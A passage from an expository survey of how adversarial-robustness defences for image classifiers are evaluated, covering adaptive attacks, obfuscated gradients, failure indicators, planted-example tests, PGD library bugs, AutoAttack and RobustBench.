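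None of these sets is a random sample, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail. The 2018 study comes closest to a census, but it covers only one conference in one year. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the designers had not released their code, and a rebuilt defence may be weaker than the original. Still, expert reviewers had accepted all the defences in the two later studies, so the rest of the field probably did not do much better.

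### What makes an attack adaptive

The tailored attacks in these studies are adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence has been completely specified, that uses knowledge of the defence, and that is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, an adaptive attack has to account for the change.

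Under this definition, whether an attack is adaptive depends on how the attacker arrived at it, which may not be apparent from the attack itself. One of the thirteen defences chose its answer by adding up four terms for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between classes, attacked that term alone, and pushed accuracy below 5%. Their attack ignored most of the defence but was still adaptive, because they had studied the defence and found that the other three terms didn't matter. If someone who had never heard of those three terms had run the same computation, the attack would not have been adaptive.

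A generic attack can also succeed. One of the nine ICLR methods was a detector that missed adversarial examples made for the original classifier without regard to the detector, so a non-adaptive attack was enough to break it. An attack on another defence, which combined several networks, is harder to classify. Tramèr and colleagues cut that defence's accuracy from 48% to 10% using ordinary PGD with more and larger steps. They had noticed that the designers' ten-step attack probably stopped too early, so their attack was adaptive, but only barely. Whether an attack is adaptive matters only when it fails and someone wants to treat the failure as evidence of robustness.

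An attack can satisfy all three conditions and still be weak. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers built two attacks against it, but both were weaker than PGD with a standard BPDA stand-in. None of their attacks handled the randomness properly. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the randomness at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%.

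An attack that adjusts itself as it runs can be mistaken for an adaptive attack. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, includes one that changes its own step size, and the designers of a defence called Sabre treated AutoAttack as adaptive. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, objects that an attack can be adaptive only in relation to a particular defence.

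Testers can only partly measure how adaptive an attack is. They can measure how much better a tailored attack does than a generic one, and whether more steps would improve it further. A tailored attack that does no better than a generic one is suspect. But these measurements compare the attack only with others the tester has tried, so they can't show that the tester understood the defence. Readers have to judge that from the reasoning behind the attack, which Tramèr and colleagues made easier by publishing their initial hypotheses and failed attempts along with the final attacks.

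They also conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence is that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. The most common of the six recurring strategies they list applied to seven defences. This is a good argument against any fixed recipe, but a much weaker one against automation by software that can read a defence's code and write a new attack.

### The 2019 guidelines

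Several of the people behind these attacks wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, with the developers of adversarial training. The paper recommends that designers state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break their own defence with adaptive attacks. They should also release the code and the trained model so that others can try to break it.

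Much of the remaining advice is about checking the attack. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If a defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the random choices. The attack should also succeed on a similar model without the defence. Testers should include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, and they should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and another breaks a different 40, accuracy is 60% against each attack, but the estimate of robust accuracy should be 20% because only 20 images withstand both.

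The guidelines describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to follow it blindly. They note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, didn't meet every item, and that a useless defence might meet them all.

The Sabre case shows that such advice achieves little if nobody applies it. The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that cleans up an input before passing it to a classifier. The paper reported about 93% accuracy with an attack budget of 0.5, which is impossible because that budget lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. It also reported that accuracy on speech recordings rose from 84% without an attack to 95% under attack. Carlini gave the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper to GPT-4, a 2023 language model,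 which identified both problems.

The faults in the code were easy to fix. Sabre's designers had tested it with a BPDA stand-in although its gradient was already usable, and this replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the stand-in by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers then released three more versions in turn:

- The second version rounded its inputs with a function that was meant to be differentiable. In effect, it returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of x, so its slope was slightly negative almost everywhere. With this function, PGD on the one-pixel model would move x from 0.4 down to 0.2, away from the adversarial example.
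- The third version rounded to eight levels and had a gradient of exactly zero, like the one-pixel model. It seemed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched off the rounding during the attack, switched it back on for the final test, and measured 0%.
- With the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

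Several factors help explain why the guidelines didn't prevent this. Nobody has to follow them, and in this case the reviewers overlooked violations that were visible in the paper. Designers usually test their own defences, and after months of work they can easily take a failed attack as proof that the defence works. Outside checks were also rare. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten proposing them. Finally, the checklist is a record of past mistakes, so a new defence can fail in a way it doesn't cover. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) similarly points out that the checklist relies mainly on human experience. How much each factor contributes is a matter of opinion, but the thirteen defences of 2020 suggest that carelessness is only part of the explanation, since most of their designers had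 at least tried to attack them.

### Five warning signs and a counterexample

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest obfuscated gradients:

1. An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
2. Attackers without access to the model's internals do better than those with full access, although the latter could use the same methods.
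3. An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time. It should always succeed, since it could replace the image altogether.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of these means that a supposedly stronger attack has failed to beat a weaker one, so the stronger attack must be faulty. The rounding model shows all of them except the first, which is absent because a single step and a thousand steps from x = 0.4 fail equally.

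A defence can have obfuscated gradients without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat defences without the signs as free of obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced it reported none of the five signs.

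Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on image classifiers with and without the noise. In one comparison, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, more than 6 points below the accuracy without it. Adversarial training still made the network fairly robust, but the noise had only made the first attack less effective.

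The five signs probably failed to reveal this because the noise weakened the gradient without making it useless. If each noisy gradient points roughly the right way, an attack with many steps still beats one with a single step, and a larger budget still helps. All the expected rankings then hold, even though every gradient attack is weaker than it should be. The evidence is incomplete, because Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the clean checklist result, and their own results cover only the first of the five comparisons.

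*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), which proposes a defence that sets some values inside the network to zero, uses similar reasoning. It concludes that there is no gradient masking, partly on the grounds that accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows and that adversarial examples made for the original model don't defeat the defended one. The noise-injection case shows why the first result is weak evidence. The second is also weak, because Tramèr and colleagues found that examples transferred from another model usually succeed less than half the time.

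An attack can also fail when the gradients are accurate. Xia and colleagues call one such case a gradient trap. Suppose an image belongs to class A. At one allowed point, the model gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so its answer is right. At another, it gives 0.49, 0.51 and 0, so its answer is wrong. The usual loss depends only on the probability of A, so it is higher at the first point, and an attack that maximises it will move towards that point and miss the error. Better gradients would only make the attack reach the first point more reliably. Using a different loss, such as one that compares A with the highest-scoring other class, fixes this.

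### A re-evaluation from 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence for image classifiers proposed in 2024, seemed more promising than most. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the layers' scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. The defence did well against AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful. When its designers optimised a blank image towards the class "cat", with no limit on the changes, the result had cat-like features. Earlier researchers had seen the same effect in models that really were robust.

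In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found so many sharp spikes that simple gradient descent was unlikely to work. They then built an attack in stages. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 for both datasets.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
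|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial examples for the simplified model, and tested them on the full defence. This changes the model on both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA changes only the backward pass. Changing both had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues in 2018, but it worked here because many of the examples also fooled the full defence. All the techniques used against the defence had been available for years. The figures come from 100 images per dataset, so they have a sampling error of several percentage points, which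 is far too small to change the conclusion that the defence fails.

The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the budget at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original defence and data.

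## Tools that check whether an attack failed for the wrong reason

In the re-evaluations described so far, someone had to study one defence and one attack closely to find the fault. Two tools make part of that work routine. One monitors an attack as it runs and flags signs of a known fault. The other hides an adversarial example in the model and tests whether the attack can find it.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built the monitoring tool in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). They argue that researchers mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines because the advice was hard to apply and no software did the checking. They compare their tool to software testing, which catches known kinds of bugs but can't guarantee that a program is free of bugs.

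### Six failures and their indicators

Pintor and colleagues linked six failures to parts of a gradient attack such as PGD. They defined an indicator for each failure, a quantity that software can compute without anyone needing to understand the defence. Their loss falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, so the attacker tries to minimise it rather than maximising it, as in the PGD formula.

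Unavailable gradients are the easiest failure to detect. The software computes the gradient at an image and issues a warning if every entry is zero or the computation fails. On the one-pixel rounding model, the warning appears before the attack takes its first step. BPDA fixes the problem by giving the attack a usable gradient.

A gradient can also exist and still be useless, either because the model makes random choices or because its loss is so jagged that the slope at one point reveals little about the next. The indicator for unstable predictions compares the loss at an image with the loss at s images very close to it:

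V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

V is the average absolute difference between L₀, the loss at the image, and Lᵢ, the loss at the i-th neighbour, divided by L₀. Pintor and colleagues used 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.001 and raised an alarm when V reached 10%. If the loss at an image is 2.0 and the neighbours' losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 0.3 / 2.0 = 15%, which raises the alarm. The fix is EOT, which averages over the model's random choices or, if the loss is jagged, over random noise added to the image.

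In a silent success, the attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. Suppose a model takes a single pixel x as input and is wrong only when x is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the attack's loss is lowest at 0.53. Starting from 0.4 with steps of 0.1, PGD moves to 0.5, overshoots to 0.6, and then alternates between the two. After ten steps it is at 0.6, where the model is right. If the software returns only the last image, the tester counts the input as robust, even though the attack reached an adversarial example five times. A nine-step attack would have ended at 0.5 and counted as a success. The check flags a run when the last image is not adversarial but an earlier one was. Returning the best image from the whole run fixes the problem.

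Incomplete optimisation means that the attack stopped while it was still making progress. The indicator uses L̂, the lowest loss found up to each step, and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

D(x) = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋ₖ| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and the threshold for D to 1%. If the best loss fell from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run, and from 0.8 to 0.5 in the last ten steps, D is 0.3 / 1.5 = 20%, far above the threshold. The fix is to take more steps or larger ones.

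Transfer failure can occur when a tester runs the attack on a substitute model, for instance because part of the real defence has no gradient. The indicator flags this failure if the resulting image fools the substitute but not the real model. To fix it, the tester has to find a substitute or a loss that accounts for every part of the defence, which Pintor and colleagues concede is hard to automate. They present the indicator as a way to measure whether an attack is adaptive, but it detects only one way an attack can fail to be adaptive. An attack that runs on the full defence can't trigger it, even if the tester never considered how the defence works.

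The check for unconstrained attack failure automatically tests for one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. It removes the limit on the size of the perturbation and raises an alarm if the attack still fails, since an attack without a limit should always succeed. The attack has probably either become stuck, for example in a flat region of the loss, or followed a gradient that points the wrong way, as in the second version of Sabre. To fix the attack, someone has to work out which loss to use instead.

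### The order of the checks

The checks follow a set order:

1. Choose the attack, its settings, the model and the test images.
2. Check ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. Repair either fault before going on, since both would make a full run pointless.
3. Run the attack on all the images.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Make the repairs and repeat the attack on the affected images.
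5. If none of these alarms goes off but the attack still fails, run it without a limit on ten images. If it fails there too, change the loss.

In steps 2 and 5, an alarm on one image out of ten is enough to report a failure.

The order matters because one failure can hide another. An attack with a zero gradient never moves, so its loss never changes and the convergence check finds no late progress. Pintor and colleagues measured a D of zero both for a defence with vanishing gradients and for a sound attack that had converged.

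Pintor and colleagues set both thresholds using the same nine image models on which they then tested the tool. For unstable predictions, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same result, because V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on the two defences with a jagged or random loss and at most 0.03 on the others. A harder test would be a defence with milder randomness, such as Parametric Noise Injection, which weakened the gradient without making it useless and was not among the nine.

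V is also too sensitive when the loss at the original image is small, because it divides by that loss. If the loss were 0.001, a difference of only 0.0001 in the neighbours' losses would trigger the alarm. Anyone rebuilding the check has to choose between two versions of it. In the paper's main text, the neighbours come from a ball with a radius of 0.001, while in the pseudo-code they come from a cube with sides of 0.001. A typical change to a CIFAR-10 image is about 16 times as long in the cube as in the ball.

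Whether an attack passes the convergence check depends partly on how many steps it runs, because D is the share of the total fall in loss that occurs in the last ten steps. In a ten-step attack, D equals 1 whenever the loss has fallen at all. If the loss falls at a steady rate, D is 10% after 100 steps but only 0.5% after 2,000, so the longer attack passes although it is still making progress. Long runs are common. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of steps per image as current best practice.

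They propose stopping PGD once it starts cycling, but cycling exposes another gap in the check. An attack that alternates between 0.5 and 0.6 makes no further progress, so D falls to zero and the attack appears to have converged. More steps wouldn't help, but smaller steps would bring it closer to the lowest loss at 0.53. To repair incomplete optimisation, they suggest only more steps or larger ones.

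### Repairing the attacks on seven defences

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. They repeated the original attacks, noted which indicators detected a problem and applied the corresponding fixes. They also ran AutoPGD, the self-adjusting attack in AutoAttack, with two different losses. The table gives the robust accuracy measured with each attack.

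| Defence | Alarms with the original attack | Original attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoPGD, logit-ratio loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
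| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked through a substitute | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

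Some repairs were simple. Defensive distillation trains a network to give such extreme probabilities that the gradient rounds to zero. Pintor and colleagues instead attacked the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities, and accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. The original 95% was wrong under either budget the paper reports, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the main text gives the budget as 0.5 and the appendix gives it as 0.3. At 0.5, as the Sabre case showed, no model should score much above chance.

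Tramèr and colleagues had already found that the ten-step attack on ensemble diversity was too short, and 100 steps were enough. The original attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector, used the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradient was so small that the image barely changed.

The attack on k-winners-take-all needed several repairs. This defence keeps only the strongest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones survive. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy samples, took more steps and returned the best image found. The original attack had found a successful image but not returned it in 23% of cases, so returning the best image would alone have lowered accuracy under attack from 67% to about 44%. All the repairs together lowered it to 9%. That figure may still be too high, because the repaired attack set off the convergence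 alarm on 6% of the images and failed on two of ten even with no limit on the size of the change.

Six of the seven defences were chosen because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known faults, but not how often they would detect unfamiliar ones. Nobody had previously broken the seventh defence, deep neural rejection. It adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, and the attack sometimes became trapped there. Four members of the team had helped to design this defence, and the team's tool reduced its accuracy from 75% to 3%.

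The AutoPGD columns show why such checks are still needed when step sizes are set automatically. AutoPGD measured 3% on Turning a Weakness into a Strength with one loss and 68% with the other. With the second loss, the attack also failed on seven of ten images when run without a limit, so a tester who had run only that version would have had a warning.

A useful alarm must also not go off when an evaluation is sound. Pintor and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps on an undefended network, which scored 0%, and on an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. No alarm went off for either. None went off for a speech-recognition network, which scored 0%, or for DREBIN, the linear Android malware detector, which scored 58% when the attacker could add five objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. A neural network that detects Windows malware scored 26% under the original attack,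 and three alarms went off, including the one for silent success, which occurred on 12% of the files.

Most of these cases where no indicator fired are weak evidence about false alarms. When an attack succeeds on every input, several of the indicators have no failure to detect. A sound attack failed on many inputs in only two cases, the adversarially trained network and DREBIN with the smaller budget.

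### A fault in four attack libraries

Most testers take PGD from a library instead of writing it themselves. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6) returned the last image of the run, even when an earlier one was adversarial. Together, the four projects had about 12,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of how many people use them. AutoAttack had a related problem in that it returned the original image when it found no adversarial example, which gives misleading results when testers try its output on a different model.

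The fault always makes a model look more robust than it is, by an amount that depends on the defence. On a smooth loss, an attack usually stays in the adversarial region once it reaches it, so the fault has little effect. On a jagged or random loss, the attack can leave the region again, so the fault is worst for defences that already resist gradient attacks for the wrong reason. Pintor and colleagues suggest re-evaluating every defence tested with this code, but they did not estimate how many scores would change.

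At least one of the libraries still has the fault. As of July 2026, the PGD code in the online documentation of Torchattacks updates the image in a loop and returns the one from the final step, without ever checking whether the model has already made a mistake. Older CleverHans code has the same structure.

The repair is easy, and other software includes it. The rai_toolbox library reports the best result over all steps by default. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* (Pintor, 2025) presents a newer library, SecML-Torch, with "known bugs fixed", but does not list the bugs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attacks and also keeps the best image. The paper calls this "an improvement over many existing libraries", which suggests that the problem was still common in 2025.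 Anyone using CleverHans, ART or Foolbox should check the installed version, or wrap the attack in a function that records the best image.

The same attack can also perform very differently from one library to another. AttackBench gives each attack an optimality score for how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks at every budget. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that AutoPGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that names the attack but not the library and version therefore omits details that can change the result considerably.

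### Six robust models that set off the last alarm

Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD on six published models with high robustness scores, five of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The unconstrained check raised an alarm for all six, and no other check did. Even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth, by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

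That conclusion is too strong for the five leaderboard models. The alarm shows that AutoPGD gets stuck on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them. The score depends on whether the attack misses adversarial examples within the budget, and the alarm doesn't show that it does.

The check may also raise alarms because a model is robust. It removes the limit but keeps the attack's number of steps and step size. The original attack on ensemble diversity took ten steps of 0.003, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.03 with or without a limit. A robust model requires larger changes before it makes a mistake, so an attack that can make only small changes will fail more often on a robust model than on a weak one. The adversarially trained network that raised no alarm fits this explanation, because PGD took 100 steps of 0.03 on it, enough to move a pixel across its full range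 three times. If AutoPGD was limited to smaller changes on the six models, the check's settings could have caused the alarms.

Later evidence also supports the five scores, which ranged from 47% to 65% across the two losses. All five models use forms of adversarial training. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) concluded that adversarial training and its variants were the only empirical defences that had held up over time. Their examples include the method used for one of the five models. Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers.

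Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and found that AutoPGD was one of four that consistently came close to the best combined result. AutoPGD is therefore unlikely to miss many adversarial examples that other known attacks would find. The five scores may still be a few points too high, but their sampling error is already about five points because each is based on 100 images.

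The model by Stutz and colleagues deserves more suspicion. It scored 90%, far above the others, but the attack never succeeded even when unconstrained, so it is no basis for that score. In the earlier experiment, the original attacks on defensive distillation and deep neural rejection also failed on all ten images when unconstrained, and both defences failed once Pintor and colleagues fixed the attacks. Stutz and colleagues trained their model to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, which may leave AutoPGD on a flat part of the loss.

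### Planting an adversarial example

An indicator's alarm is indirect evidence, because it reveals a symptom rather than a missed adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly on a model that is guaranteed to have an adversarial example. They compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer should be able to reject an evaluation because its attack is too weak, without having to break the defence.

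SoundnessBench, described earlier, hides adversarial examples to catch faulty verification tools. Zimmermann and colleagues hide them in the defence itself, separately for each test image:

1. Create 999 random variations of the image inside the budget, plus one variation at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Run the original image and all the variations through the network up to its last layer, and record the results.
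3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the 999 variations in class A and the corner image in class B. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the network with the new last layer.

The corner image is now an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the budget and the model classifies it differently from the original image. Everything before the last layer is unchanged, so any trick there that spoils the gradient remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's outputs to the range of the old ones, since some attacks fail when a model's scores are very large or very small.

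The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an input that the new network puts in class B. An attack must score at least 95% to pass. For comparison, the test also tries random changes to the images. If these often succeed, the planted examples are too easy to find, and passing is only weak evidence that the attack works.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with flawed evaluations, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the original attacks failed the test, including attacks on two defences that nobody had previously broken.

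One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted example on only 4% of the images because of a coding mistake. Some layers of the network kept updating their statistics, so the model changed as the attack ran. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 100%, and the measured robust accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

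The test score estimates how often an attack finds an adversarial example when one exists, which testers usually don't know. If an attack finds only 4% of adversarial examples, and a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has one, the attack's failure on that image should lower the estimate only to 49%. This calculation assumes that natural adversarial examples are about as hard to find as planted ones, which nobody can check without finding the natural ones.

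The other newly broken defence, by Yang and colleagues, was a detector. Detectors need two versions of the test, because an attack might find the planted example without accounting for the detector. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example as natural. In the inverted version, the detector flags it, and the attack must find a flagged example. The original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. An attack by Zimmermann and colleagues that targeted the classifier and detector together scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

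### What the planted test misses

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move away from the model's answer instead of the correct label. If the model was already wrong about an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The planted test can't expose this fault, because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. The silent-success indicator might have caught it if the software compared the answers with the true labels, since the attack would start from a wrong answer and end at a right one.

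In the other case, random changes found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. They suggest many more variations in class A might have helped.

Four attacks that had broken the defences they targeted also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even stronger attacks exist. Their results for one of the four defences, designed by Mustafa and colleagues, support this. The defence kept 32.32% accuracy under its designers' PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under a third attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, PGD and AutoPGD scored lower on the test, while the third attack still found the examples every time. A failed test therefore means that the measured accuracy is probably too high, and it gives no reason to think that a broken defence works.

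All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the result of 11 out of 13 measures only how often the test catches a bad evaluation. Nine of the improved attacks passed, which provides some information about false alarms. But it is unclear whether the other four were false alarms, because nobody knows the true robust accuracy of those defences.

Testers have some freedom in setting the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. A designer who wants to pass could keep making it easier until any attack would succeed. Reporting the success rate of random changes guards against this, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't specify how much more often the attack must succeed than random changes do.

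The test also takes more work than the indicators, because it requires a new last layer for every image. But it works for any kind of attack, while the indicators apply only to gradient attacks. It suits networks with a linear last layer, which most standard designs have. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two defences with other kinds of output, but they expect adapting it to be harder or impossible for classifiers that compare how well several generative models explain an image.

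### Faults that neither tool detects

An attack that triggers none of the failure indicators and finds every planted example still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their indicators, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient.

A weak attack could pass both the planted test and the indicators if it falls into the gradient trap that Xia and colleagues identified. The trap requires at least two wrong classes to share the probability that the right class loses, so it can't occur in the planted test, which has only one wrong class. The indicators may also miss it, because the gradients are accurate and the attack converges. Without a budget, the attack might escape the trap and succeed, in which case the last check wouldn't flag a problem either.

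Both tools look for attacks that are too weak, so they don't detect attacks that break the rules. They would have missed the oversized changes in the first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, because none of the six indicators measures the size of the change, and a larger budget would only make a planted example easier to find. Catching that mistake requires a separate check, like the one Zhang and colleagues added afterwards.

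## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and automated attackers

Defences tested with different attacks are hard to compare, even if the flaws in each attack have been repaired. Suppose one team attacks its defence with ten steps of PGD and reports 60% robust accuracy, while another uses 1,000 steps and reports 55%. The second defence may well be the better one. A standard test removes such differences by fixing the data, the perturbation budget, the attacks with all their settings, and the rule for combining their results. But it can't supply what an attacker would learn by studying a particular defence, and an attack needs that knowledge to be adaptive.

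### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard robustness test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because defences kept failing even when their designers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. Croce and Hein blamed PGD's fixed step size, the usual cross-entropy loss, and the habit of testing with PGD alone.

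AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right class.
- AutoPGD with a logit-ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another.
- FAB, which follows gradients to the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the worst change within a budget.
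- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, with 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoPGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It would halve the step size of the attack in the previous section that jumped back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6, because only every other step raised the loss.

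The logit-ratio loss uses the scores z that the model computes before turning them into probabilities:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the right class, max z_i is the highest score of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the right class has the highest, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the second class drops to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. The logit ratio is −300/600, still −0.5. The version aimed at a chosen class has a slightly different denominator, but multiplying the scores doesn't change it either.

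Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free because the tester has nothing to tune. The attacks have settings, such as the 75% threshold, but Croce and Hein fixed them once and used the same values for every dataset and every deterministic model.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the accuracy found by an attack with 180 restarts. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

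| Defence | No attack | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

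The four attacks give fairly similar results on adversarially trained models but differ widely on other defences. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, did better than the other three. A tester who used any one of these attacks alone would have badly misjudged at least one defence. Croce and Hein offer the package as a "minimal test" for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

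### RobustBench

A suite that needs no tuning can also be used to rank models publicly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack under the same perturbation budget, which in the main version is 8/255 for CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet. Designers have to publish a paper and share the trained model, and the organisers then run the test themselves. The organisers temporarily accept some entries without a model, but mark them as unverified.

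The organisers also require that a model have gradients that are generally not zero, make no random choices, and not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without becoming much safer. The rule against randomness excludes randomized smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions could bias the leaderboard.

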